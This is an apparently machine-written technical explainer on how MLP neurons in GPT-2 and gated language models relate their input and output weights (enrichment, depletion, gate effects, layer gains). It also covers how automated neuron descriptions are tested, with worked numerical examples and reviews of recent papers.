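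The cosine gives the direction of the change but not its size. For example, ignoring normalisation, a ReLU neuron with no bias and a w_in of length 1 has an activation of 2 when the residual stream has a component of 2 along w_in. If the neuron's cosine is −1, output weights of length 0.1 lower that component to 1.8, output weights of length 1 remove it completely, and output weights of length 2 change it to −2.

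The dot product w_in·w_out distinguishes them. When such a neuron is active, it multiplies the stream's dot product with w_in by 1 + w_in·w_out, which is 0.9, 0 and −1 in the three cases. The cosine is still better for comparing directions, because a neuron with large weights can have a large dot product even if its input and output weights are almost orthogonal. Researchers who claim that a neuron deletes a direction should report both.

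The next normalisation can also make later readings smaller even when the cosine is positive. In the running example with RMSNorm, the first neuron's cosine is 0.6, but a second neuron with the same w_in would read 1.26 from the stream before the first neuron writes to it and 1.14 afterwards. The component along w_in grows, but the part at right angles makes the whole stream longer, and normalisation divides by that length. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two dimensions and its stream, (2, 1), already points mostly along w_in. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, one reading direction is usually a small part of the total, so a positive cosine will normally raise later readings too.

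### The suggestion that neurons delete information

The idea of comparing a neuron's input and output weights goes back at least to a side remark by Elhage and colleagues. They argued that space in the residual stream must be scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream. Some components might therefore specialise in clearing space by reading a direction and writing its negative. They had seen MLP neurons with very negative cosines between their input and output weights, and suggested that these neurons might be clearing space in this way. They added that such neurons might delete information only in some contexts, which would make them part of a specific computation rather than a general means of freeing space.

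The best direct evidence of this kind of clearing comes from attention heads. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examined GELU-4L, a small four-layer model, and found that six of the eight heads in layer 2 (counting from 0) together erase about 91% of the output of one head in layer 0 by writing in the opposite direction.

A later head could write in the opposite direction for some unrelated reason, so the study also stopped the six heads from reading the early head's output. With this change, 0.91 of that output remained along its own direction after layer 2's attention, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads reading the early head's output. A negative cosine shows that a neuron is wired to do something similar, but not that the model relies on it, and the result for heads may not hold for neurons.

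### What the cosines look like in GPT-2 and Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues computed the cosine for every neuron in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, and found an unexpectedly strong relation between it and how often the neuron's activation is above zero. Almost all very frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network (about the first six of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers) and have few counterparts in other copies of the model.

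Gurnee and colleagues offer no explanation for this relation, or for the high cosines they mention in connection with universal neurons.

One possible explanation fits the idea of deletion. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input and output weight vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.8, and a bias of 3. Suppose also that two inputs have components of 2 and −2 along w_in. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron's activations are 5 and 1, so it lowers the components by 4 and 0.8, to −2 and −2.8. Neither is closer to zero, but the difference between them has shrunk from 4 to 0.8. If the layer's fixed bias vector adds 2.4 along w_in, the components become 0.4 and −0.4.

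A neuron that is nearly always active can thus remove most of the variation between inputs along w_in, whereas one that is active only on positive values would leave negative values unchanged. General housekeeping would need the first type, while conditional deletion would suit the second. On this account, the frequently active neurons in GPT-2 look more like housekeeping neurons, but only an ablation could confirm this.

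The cosines in all three models stay roughly between −0.8 and 0.8. Since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, at least about 36% of the squared length of each neuron's output weight vector is perpendicular to w_in. Even the most strongly depleting or enriching neurons in these models therefore do more than erase or amplify the direction they read. Gerstner and Schütze found something similar in gated models and take it to mean that neurons add related information instead of repeating what is already there. That reading is reasonable, but the limit alone doesn't show that the added information is related to what was there.

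Gerstner and Schütze also contrast GPT-2, where depletion neurons appear in early layers, with gated models, where they are more common in late layers. They take this as a sign that gated models are organised quite differently inside. However, Gurnee and colleagues' remark about depth concerns the most frequently active neurons, so GPT-2's later layers could still contain rarely active neurons with negative cosines. The two groups of models also differ in size and training data, so we can't attribute the contrast to gating alone.

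### How large is a large cosine?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. If we take one direction as the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, which has length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which gives the standard deviation of 1/√d.

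In 4,096 dimensions, common for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. In the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium, it is 1/32, or about 0.031. If all 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium had random weights, we would expect the most extreme cosine to be about 0.14 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than we would expect by chance.

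Other neurons in the layer also write along w_in, and their small cosines add up. Suppose 1,000 other neurons in GPT-2 medium are as active as the one we are studying, and their output weights have the same length as its own but point in random directions. Their total contribution along w_in has a standard deviation of √1,000/32, or about 0.99 times the length that one neuron writes. A neuron with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.6 times that length. The cosine correctly describes the neuron's own contribution, but the layer as a whole could easily lower the component along w_in even when this neuron raises it.

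Random directions are also too weak a baseline, because training doesn't spread weights evenly over all dimensions. If a layer's weights lay mostly within 64 of the 4,096 dimensions, unrelated neurons would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/8. A cosine of 0.2 would then be 1.6 standard deviations from zero instead of 12.8.

Directions shared across neurons cause a worse problem. Suppose every w_in and w_out in a layer has length 1, each w_in is 0.6 times a common direction plus a random part, and each w_out is −0.6 times the same direction plus another random part. Each neuron's cosine will be about 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36, so the whole layer will appear to consist of depletion neurons. But the cosine would be about as negative if we paired one neuron's w_in with any other neuron's w_out.

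A shuffled baseline would show this. For each layer, we compute the cosine between every w_in and every w_out and compare the neurons' own pairs with the mismatched ones. A layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, so a single matrix multiplication gives almost 17 million mismatched pairs. In the imaginary layer, both kinds of pair average −0.36, so on average it makes no difference whether the two vectors come from the same neuron. If one neuron had a cosine of −0.8, then −0.44 of that would be specific to it.

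The baseline doesn't change what a neuron does to the stream. A neuron with a cosine of −0.36 writes against its reading direction whether or not its neighbours do the same. Comparing the cosine with the baseline tests whether the model has learned to match this particular input with this particular output, which is usually what we want to know when we give a neuron a name like "depletion neuron".

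Gurnee and colleagues present their cosines without either baseline. Gerstner and Schütze chose a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which they describe as relatively permissive. A cosine of 0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but we would need the cosines of mismatched pairs to know how unusual it is among trained weights.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, made a related comparison, mainly in GPT-2 medium. They multiplied each neuron's reading and output weights by the matrix of token vectors to get a list of top tokens for each. A neuron's two lists overlapped more than the lists of randomly paired reading and output weights. This is evidence that the pairing matters, but the measure can only detect similarity. If w_out points exactly opposite to w_in, the top tokens of one are the bottom tokens of the other,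 so the lists don't overlap and the neuron's input and output look unrelated.

Ahmad and colleagues also used random re-pairing to test whether the match between a core neuron and a later component predicts how strongly the two interact. They shuffled the match scores among the later components 20,000 times per model. This tests connections between components rather than the pairing of input and output weights within a neuron, but the same approach would work for that pairing.

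### Normalisation can change the answer

The normalisation step multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a learned factor, called the gain, before the neuron reads it. If g is the vector of gains and x is the normalised stream before this multiplication, the neuron computes w_in·(g ⊙ x), where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. This equals (g ⊙ w_in)·x, so the neuron effectively reads the direction g ⊙ w_in rather than w_in. Researchers call replacing w_in with g ⊙ w_in "folding the gain into the weights".

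Suppose w_in = (1, 1) and w_out = (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, so the neuron seems to write at right angles to what it reads. But if the gain is (1, 0.1), the effective reading weights are (1, 0.1), because the neuron hardly sees the second coordinate. The cosine becomes

(1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) / (√1.01 × √2) ≈ 0.63,

which makes it an enrichment neuron under a cut-off of 0.5. With a gain of (0.1, 1), the cosine would be −0.63 and the same pair of weight vectors would belong to a depletion neuron.

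We should use the folded version because the neuron writes to the stream itself, so its output should be compared with the direction it reads in the stream, not with a direction in a rescaled copy. Some models, such as Gemma 2, also apply a gain to the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and in those models that gain should be folded into w_out. Ahmad and colleagues fold in both gains when they compare components.

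GPT-2 needs one more correction because its normalisation, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of all coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream therefore has no effect on later computation, so Gurnee and colleagues subtract each weight vector's average from its coordinates. For example, w_in = (2, 1, 0) and w_out = (0, 1, 2) have a cosine of 0.2. After the subtraction, they become (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), and the cosine is −1. Models that use RMSNorm don't need this step, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract an average.

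Dar and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, they say, it changes only magnitudes and not directions. Dividing the stream by its length does change only its magnitude, but the two examples show that applying the gain or subtracting the average can also change its direction. Gerstner and Schütze omit the gain from their description of a neuron, noting that some models, such as OLMo, don't have one. For models that do, we shouldn't compare folded cosines with unfolded ones.

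### Similar directions and similar meanings

A cosine compares two directions. Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating this as equivalent to comparing two concepts, and simple examples show how the two comparisons can differ.

Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents Ireland and (0.6, 0.8) represents Dublin. A neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin is our running example, with a cosine of 0.6. It counts as an enrichment neuron, but most people would say it recalls a fact about Ireland rather than strengthening the idea of Ireland. From the cosine alone, we can't distinguish this neuron from one that writes a mixture of Ireland and something unrelated.

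A cosine of zero can mislead in the opposite way. Two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are to (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71 each. Gerstner and Schütze use this fact to explain how the two reading vectors of a gated neuron can both detect the same concept, but it also applies to the input and output weights of an ordinary neuron. Suppose (1, 1) is the vector for "tea", and a ReLU neuron reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). If the stream is (1, 1), the neuron has an activation of 1 and changes the stream to (1, 2). This raises the dot product with "tea" from 2 to 3, so the neuron detects tea and strengthens it even though the cosine between its input and output weights is zero.

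The same mismatch can arise when a model represents a word in the text differently from the same word as a prediction. A neuron like the "weather" detector in OPT reads the direction in which the model stores the current word, and its output weights point away from the vector for "weather" in W_U. If the model has separate matrices for input and output tokens, these two directions could be almost perpendicular. A list of tokens would then show that the neuron detects a word and suppresses it, but the cosine would be close to zero.

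## What input-output types do gated neurons fall into, and do they act as named?

A gated neuron reads the residual stream with two vectors, w_in and w_gate, so a single cosine can't describe how its output vector, w_out, relates to its input. Gerstner and Schütze compute the cosine between each pair of these three vectors and use the results to sort every neuron in a model into one of six classes. This takes less than a minute per model on one GPU.

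Class names such as "enrichment" and "depletion" describe what a neuron does to the residual stream when its gate is open, so we also need to look at activations to tell whether it acts as named.

### Six classes from three cosines

Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change what a gated neuron computes. It also leaves the cosine between them unchanged, but it reverses the signs of their cosines with w_gate. For example, if w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0.6, 0.8) and w_out = (0.8, 0.6), then cos(w_in, w_out) is 0.96, cos(w_gate, w_out) is 0.8 and cos(w_gate, w_in) is 0.6. After the reversal, they are 0.96, −0.8 and −0.6. The sign of cos(w_gate, w_out) therefore means nothing on its own, and Gerstner and Schütze use only its absolute value.

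They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size is at least 0.5. This gives three possibilities for cos(w_in, w_out) and two for the size of cos(w_gate, w_out), so there are six classes. In the invented examples below, one direction in the stream favours "tea" as the next word and another favours nouns in general.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | An invented neuron, when its gate is open |
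|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | positive | large | If the stream favours "tea", the neuron makes it favour "tea" more. |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | near 0 | If the stream favours a noun, the neuron strengthens any signal for or against "tea". |
| Depletion | negative | large | If the stream favours "tea", the neuron makes it favour "tea" less. |
| Conditional depletion | negative | near 0 | If the stream favours a noun, the neuron weakens any signal for or against "tea". |
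| Proportional change | near 0 | large | If the stream favours "tea", the neuron adds "tea" when a noun is likely and subtracts it when a noun is unlikely. |
| Orthogonal output | near 0 | near 0 | If the stream favours a noun and the text is about breakfast, the neuron adds "tea". |

Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the first five classes input manipulators, because they write along at least one of the directions they read.

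If every cosine were exactly 0, 1 or −1, the cosines of w_gate and w_in with w_out would usually determine the cosine between w_gate and w_in. For example, if both were parallel to w_out, they would also be parallel to each other. Real neurons can have intermediate cosines, so this doesn't always hold. If w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) and w_out = (0.71, 0.71), both reading vectors have a cosine of 0.71 with the output but are perpendicular to each other. Gerstner and Schütze call this an atypical enrichment neuron. Every class except orthogonal output has an atypical variant, in which w_gate and w_in are less or more alike than the class name implies.

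### Double checking

In several neurons that Gerstner and Schütze looked at closely, w_gate and w_in are far from parallel, yet both seem to detect the same concept. They call this double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third.

Suppose (1, 1) is the direction for "tea". A single-check neuron has w_gate = w_in = (1, 0). A double-check neuron has w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, their activations are as follows:

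| Stream | Dot product with (1, 1) | Single-check activation | Double-check activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 3.52 | −1.76 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Apart from small values from closed gates, the single-check neuron has a positive activation whenever the first coordinate is positive, which is half of the plane. The double-check neuron has one only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. The stream (2, −1) has a cosine of only 0.32 with "tea", but it activates the single-check neuron more strongly than "tea" does. It doesn't activate the double-check neuron positively, because its second coordinate is negative.

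Double checking makes a detector stricter, and it can also reverse the neuron's effect. In the second row, the activation is −1.76, so the neuron subtracts a large multiple of w_out. If w_out promotes "tea", the neuron suppresses "tea" whenever the gate is open and the linear reading is negative. This could be useful to the model, since a failed check is a sign that "tea" is wrong, but a description of the neuron's positive activations would leave it out.

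Gerstner and Schütze suggest that w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular in most neurons because double checking is useful. This is the weaker part of their argument, since two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular and a cosine near zero needs no special explanation. Better evidence would be that both vectors are clearly similar to the same token or concept more often than randomly paired reading vectors are. Gerstner and Schütze found such neurons among ones they had chosen for being easy to interpret, so we don't know how common they are.

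### The classes in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of twelve gated models with about 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they present as representative, 25% of neurons are input manipulators, and the share rises to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons.

For OLMo-7B-0424, they give the counts for all 352,256 neurons:

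| Class | Typical | Atypical | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 24 | 236 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | 243 | 604 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | none | 54.6% |

Input manipulators make up 45% of this model's neurons, almost twice their share in Llama-3.2-3B. Conditional enrichment is the largest class of input manipulators in both models.

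Unconditional enrichment neurons are very rare. OLMo-7B has about 470 conditional enrichment neurons for every neuron in the two enrichment columns. Gerstner and Schütze think conditional neurons are more common because two different readings allow more precise detection. A related reason is that a neuron whose w_gate and w_in point the same way computes roughly the square of a single reading when that reading is positive, which hardly requires two sets of weights.

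The mix of classes also changes with depth. In all twelve models, conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive there and negative at the end. The late layers have relatively few input manipulators, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the middle or later layers. The first layer follows no common pattern across models.

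The phrase "later layers tend towards depletion" describes a shift of the whole distribution to slightly below zero, but few neurons meet the definition of depletion. OLMo-7B has 847 of them, including the atypical ones. Adding conditional depletion neurons brings the total to 13,330, only about a ninth of the number of conditional enrichment neurons.

The cut-off of 0.5 also hides a lot of variation among "orthogonal output" neurons. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted each neuron by its cosines, they found no cluster around zero. Many neurons labelled orthogonal belong to clusters centred above or below zero, so they write somewhat along w_in or against it. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as orthogonal, although 16% of the squared length of its output lies along the direction it reads.

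Dam and Gopalakrishnan instead call a neuron strengthening if the dot product of w_in and w_out is positive after they fold in the normalisation gain, and weakening otherwise. By this definition, 53% to 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models are strengthening. Both papers find that positive alignment is common in these layers, but statements such as "a quarter of neurons manipulate their input" depend heavily on the threshold.

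### Do the classes correspond to stages of processing?

Gerstner and Schütze connect the pattern across layers to two earlier accounts. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes an early step of factual recall in which the model adds related information to its representation of the subject. If a text mentions Denmark, for example, the model might add information about Copenhagen and the Danish language before any question about them comes up. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) divides the layers into stages, including "feature engineering", which resembles this early step, and later "residual sharpening", in which the model removes information it doesn't need for the next token.

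Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons do much of the early processing and depletion neurons do much of the late sharpening. A cosine of 0.5 to 0.8 fits the first suggestion, because a neuron in that range writes something similar but not identical to what it reads. They also mention several conditional enrichment neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activate on country names, such as Denmark and Thailand, though they didn't search for them systematically.

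So far, the main evidence is that the neurons and the stages occur at similar depths. This is weak support because many properties of neurons change with depth, and any that peaked in the early-middle layers would match the enrichment stage equally well. The May 2025 version of the paper contains no ablations but describes plans to test the idea with them.

A fair test would be to ablate the conditional enrichment neurons in layers 7 to 11 of Llama-3.2-3B and, separately, an equal number of other neurons from the same layers with similar output lengths and activations. If the explanation is right, the first ablation should damage factual recall much more than the second, but do similar damage to predictions that don't depend on facts. For depletion neurons, the test would have to show that ablating them leaves information in the residual stream that the model no longer needs.

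*Weakening Neurons* (2026), by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, continues this research but uses the terms strengthening and weakening instead of emphasizing enrichment and depletion. According to Oh and colleagues, it compares neurons with mismatched pairs of weights, a baseline that the 2025 classification lacked. Dam and Gopalakrishnan cite its finding that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. This is surprising given their name, because a weakening neuron with a negative gate value strengthens what it reads.

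### How often the gate is open

A closed gate reverses a neuron's role, and we can calculate how strongly from the neuron's effect on its own linear reading. If w_in has length 1 and we ignore normalisation, the reading w_in·x becomes

(w_in·x) · [1 + Swish(w_gate·x)·(w_in·w_out)].

Suppose a neuron has w_in·w_out = 0.6. If w_out also has length 1 and is perpendicular to w_gate, this is a conditional enrichment neuron. When w_gate·x is 2, Swish is 1.76 and the bracket is 2.06, so the neuron roughly doubles what it reads. When w_gate·x is −1, Swish is −0.27 and the bracket is 0.84, so the neuron removes 16% of what it reads. For a conditional depletion neuron with w_in·w_out = −0.6, the bracket is −0.06 when w_gate·x is 2, so the neuron removes slightly more than the whole reading and leaves a small one with the opposite sign. When w_gate·x is −1, it adds 16%.

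The names are therefore correct only while the gate is open, as Gerstner and Schütze point out. Their GLUScope paper also reports a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's cos(w_in, w_out) and how often its gate is open. They don't give the coefficient, and their sample code computes it only for layer 15. They also prepare the weights as described in a 2025 draft of *Weakening Neurons*, so these cosines may differ slightly from those used for the six classes.

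The correlation resembles what Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, where the most frequently active neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. In both kinds of model, neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights tend to be active more often.

For enrichment neurons, the correlation means that the gate is usually closed and the neuron usually takes away a little of what it reads. This is compatible with the idea that they enrich concepts. A neuron that adds information about Denmark should open its gate only for the rare text about Denmark. On all other text, its linear reading may be positive or negative for unrelated reasons, and the neuron shrinks it slightly. The name would then describe the neuron's rare but large effect.

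Counting open gates isn't enough to determine which of these matters more to the model, because the total effect also depends on how far the gates open, how long the output vectors are and what the rest of the layer does.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

We can measure the combined effect by adding a small amount of some direction to the stream just before an MLP and observing how the MLP's output changes. The layer's gain is the change along that same direction per unit added. If we add 1 unit of "tea" and the MLP writes 0.3 units less of "tea" than before, the gain is −0.3 and 0.7 units remain after the layer. A gain of 0.3 would amplify the added unit to 1.3.

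For a small change, each neuron has a direction r along which its activation grows fastest. If u is the direction that we add, with length 1, the neuron contributes (r·u)(w_out·u) to the gain. Averaged over all possible directions in d dimensions, this becomes r·w_out / d. If we ignore normalisation again and assume that w_gate is perpendicular to w_out,

r·w_out = Swish(w_gate·x)·(w_in·w_out).

The layer's average gain is the sum of these products over all neurons, divided by d, so a positive cosine can raise or lower it, depending on the gate.

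Enrichment neurons can together shrink the average direction. Suppose ten of them have w_in·w_out = 0.6, nine with a gate reading of −1 and one with a gate reading of 1. The nine closed gates contribute 9 × (−0.27) × 0.6 ≈ −1.45 and the open one contributes 0.73 × 0.6 ≈ 0.44, so the sum is about −1.01. If the open neuron's gate reading were 4 instead, it would contribute 2.36 and the sum would be about +0.90. The layer's gain would change sign even though the cosines and the number of open gates stayed the same.

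Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured ten gated models, using the layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the way through each, which include most of the region where conditional enrichment is common. The average gain there was between −0.15 and −0.46, so the MLPs wrote against what they read, as described earlier. This negative gain came mainly from neurons with closed gates. In seven of the ten models, leaving out every contribution from closed gates brought the average gain to within 0.023 of zero. Open strengthening neurons did amplify what they read, as their name suggests, but open weakening neurons largely cancelled this effect. In Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini and OLMo-1B, open weakening neurons also clearly contributed to the negative gain.

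An experiment by Dam and Gopalakrishnan, run without retraining, supports this explanation. In each layer, they zeroed the half of the gate values that were smallest in size, most of which came from closed gates. The models still worked, and the shrinking fell to 74–89% of its original strength. As a control, they zeroed randomly chosen values from open gates until the model's loss had risen by the same amount. The shrinking then stayed at 98–102% of its original strength, so general damage to the model can't explain the first result.

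OLMo-1B's training also supports this. Weakening neurons with open gates caused the shrinking at first, and strengthening neurons with closed gates took over later. In every gated model that Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed through training, the alignment of w_in and w_out rose along with the shrinking from closed gates. A layer can therefore gain enrichment neurons, judged by their weights, while removing more of what it reads.

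Between a fifth and a third of the directions still have a positive gain, so the same layer can shrink most directions while enriching a particular concept. One exception to the result, outside these ten models, is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that sends each token to a few of 32 separate MLPs per layer. Its MLPs didn't reduce what the previous layer had written.

### Does shrinking mean that the model rejects information?

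A layer whose output opposes the previous layer's could be correcting that layer's errors. Patrawala and colleagues (2025) proposed this for neighbouring layers, with one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. Error correction would also be a natural explanation for the depletion in Gerstner and Schütze's sharpening stage.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether an MLP treats the previous layer's output differently from other directions. They compared that output with the same layer's output at a different token, which would not need correcting at this position. In every gated model, the MLP shrank the output from the other token slightly more. This is strong evidence that most of the shrinking is not a response to particular information.

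The finding doesn't rule out sharpening in the last layers, because the measurements stop five eighths of the way through the model. They also concern whole directions written by a layer, so a few neurons could still remove particular features. But when a later layer writes against some information, we can no longer infer that the model rejects that information.

The last layers are also where weights and behaviour seem to differ most clearly. Oh and colleagues compare each neuron's output weights with the direction that most increases its activation, averaged over real inputs. For a gated neuron, this average includes the gate value, so the comparison can have the opposite sign to cos(w_in, w_out). In OLMo-1B, the 16 most strongly coupled neurons of each block mostly write against the direction that activates them, but in the last block they amplify it.

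The weights suggest the reverse order. In OLMo-1B, as in the other eleven models, the median cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in early layers and negative at the end. Closed gates would explain the contradiction, because they reverse the sign in both places. However, the two results describe different neurons. The weight result is a median over a layer, while the other covers only the 16 strongest neurons in each block. Settling the matter would require computing both measures for all neurons in the same layers.

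### Opposite weights with a similar effect

Gerstner and Schütze contrast gated models, where depletion comes late, with GPT-2, where it comes early. The measurements of whole layers also change how we should interpret this contrast, since opposite cosines can have a similar effect in the two designs.

In an ordinary neuron, the gain depends on the slope of the activation function and not on its value:

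r·w_out = f′(w_in·x + b)·(w_in·w_out).

GELU's slope is positive for most inputs and never falls below about −0.13. An ordinary neuron with a negative cosine therefore shrinks what it reads on most inputs. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report median cosines of −0.10 in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and −0.36 in Pythia-160M, and the MLPs of all three shrink the average direction. Oh and colleagues found the same tendency in GELU models they trained themselves. In three copies of a 405-million-parameter model, 83% of neurons write against the direction that activates them.

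Gated models reach a similar result with mostly positive cosines and mostly closed gates, so we can't conclude from the different cosines that the layers affect the residual stream differently. We also can't assume that similar models have the same effect, since OPT-1.3B, another ordinary model, doesn't shrink the average direction in the layers that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured.

### Gains along meaningful directions

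An average over all directions may give little information about the ones a person would want to understand. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) constructed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, in models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, a language model wrote 1,000 stories about one concept and 1,000 matching stories about its opposite. The direction is the difference between the average residual streams on the two sets. Adding it to the stream while a model writes makes the text express the concept more strongly, so the direction both correlates with the concept and affects the model's behaviour.

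Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that testing whether MLPs single out particular features would need a dictionary of features, and these directions could serve as one. If a layer shrank them less than it shrank random directions, the average gain would overstate how much of a concept the layer removes.

Even that measurement wouldn't show what any single neuron does, because the gain along one concept depends on all the neurons that read or write part of it, including neurons that affect each other's directions. For every pair of neurons in a layer, Oh and colleagues measured how strongly each reads what the other writes and multiplied the two values. In the middle layers of their 405-million-parameter models, neurons paired with themselves accounted for only about a third of the total. The rest came from pairs of different neurons, which a cosine between one neuron's own weights can't detect.

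However, concept directions would allow a more direct test of the enrichment hypothesis than depth does. A researcher could take the conditional enrichment neurons whose w_in is most similar to the direction for honesty and measure the layer's gain along that direction with and without them, both on text about honesty and on unrelated text. If these neurons act as named, removing them should lower the gain on text about honesty and raise it slightly on unrelated text, where their gates are mostly closed.

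## Do the three analyses agree about the same neuron?

The three analyses measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. We can test agreement better by trying to predict the result of one analysis from another, for example by using the tokens that a neuron promotes to predict which text activates it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares input-centred and output-centred descriptions of 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. It makes the same comparison for 9,600 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in three other models. SAE features are learned combinations of activations rather than single neurons. Most of them are exactly zero on most text, which affects the scores so much that we have to read the two sets of results separately.

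### Three ways to describe the same neuron

In each method, GPT-4o mini writes a short description of the neuron, but it receives different evidence:

- With MaxAct, it sees the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly.
- With VocabProj, it sees the 50 tokens that the output weights promote most and the 50 that they suppress most.
- With TokenChange, it sees the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers hold the neuron's activation at a high value. They measure the change on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each.

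MaxAct is input-centred, while VocabProj and TokenChange are output-centred. TokenChange is slower per neuron than VocabProj because it runs the model, but it includes the response of later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

For the neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation scoring. They call this method MaxAct++.

Two further methods combine the evidence. In one, GPT-4o mini writes a single description from all the sentences and tokens at once. The other joins the three finished descriptions.

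### Testing a description on inputs and on outputs

The input test checks whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads only the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five unrelated ones. The neuron's activation on a sentence is its highest value at any token. The description passes if this activation is higher on average for the first five sentences than for the unrelated ones.

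This test is lenient. A description passes with averages of 0.6 and 0.5 just as it does with 6 and 0.5. The unrelated sentences contain no near misses, so a description that is too broad can easily pass, as in simulation scoring. The test uses only the highest value in each sentence, so a gated neuron's strong negative activations don't count.

The output test uses steering, which means fixing a neuron's activation while the model generates text and observing how the text changes. The model continues three short openings, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens at each of four activation levels, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 texts. The researchers repeat this with two randomly chosen neurons to produce two more sets. GPT-4o mini then reads all three sets and picks the one that best fits the neuron's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

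The same activation could be harmless for one neuron and ruin the text for another, so the researchers choose each neuron's activation levels by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They measure this effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without steering, which is 0 if they are the same and grows as they move apart. They then pick the activations that bring the divergence to 0.25 and 0.5. At higher divergences, the text often broke down. For example, steering one SAE feature for purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over.

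Steering directly tests whether a neuron can have the effect in its description, but it is a less direct test of what the neuron normally does, because a neuron with a weak effect may need an activation far outside its usual range to reach the target. The test also somewhat favours output-centred descriptions, because the judge is instructed to look for words from the description, and descriptions based on token lists tend to contain the words that steering produces.

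### The scores

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. The SAE features are from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Evidence for the description | Neurons, input test | SAE features, input test | SAE features, steering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| MaxAct++ | 89.8 | not tested | not tested |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
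| All evidence in one prompt | 86.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Three descriptions joined | 84.9 | 39.1 | 55.5 |

The neurons' higher input scores don't show that the neurons are easier to describe than SAE features. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so the two averages rarely tie and a useless description passes by chance about half the time. An SAE feature is often zero on all ten sentences, which makes the averages tie. A tie counts as a failure, so a useless description scores close to zero.

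VocabProj's 71.2% for neurons therefore overstates how often its descriptions are good. If good descriptions always pass and useless ones pass half the time, the score is p + (1 − p)/2, where p is the share of descriptions that are good. A score of 71.2% then means that p is about 42%. The same calculation gives a p of 71% for MaxAct. On this rough estimate, the tokens that a neuron promotes or suppresses are informative about its inputs for fewer than half of the neurons.

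Output-centred descriptions of the neurons did better than MaxAct and MaxAct++ on the steering test, but no method did well. The best scores for these neurons and for SAE features from Gemma-2's MLP layers were 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for SAE features of the residual stream in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. If useless descriptions pass a third of the time, a score of 50% means only a quarter are good.

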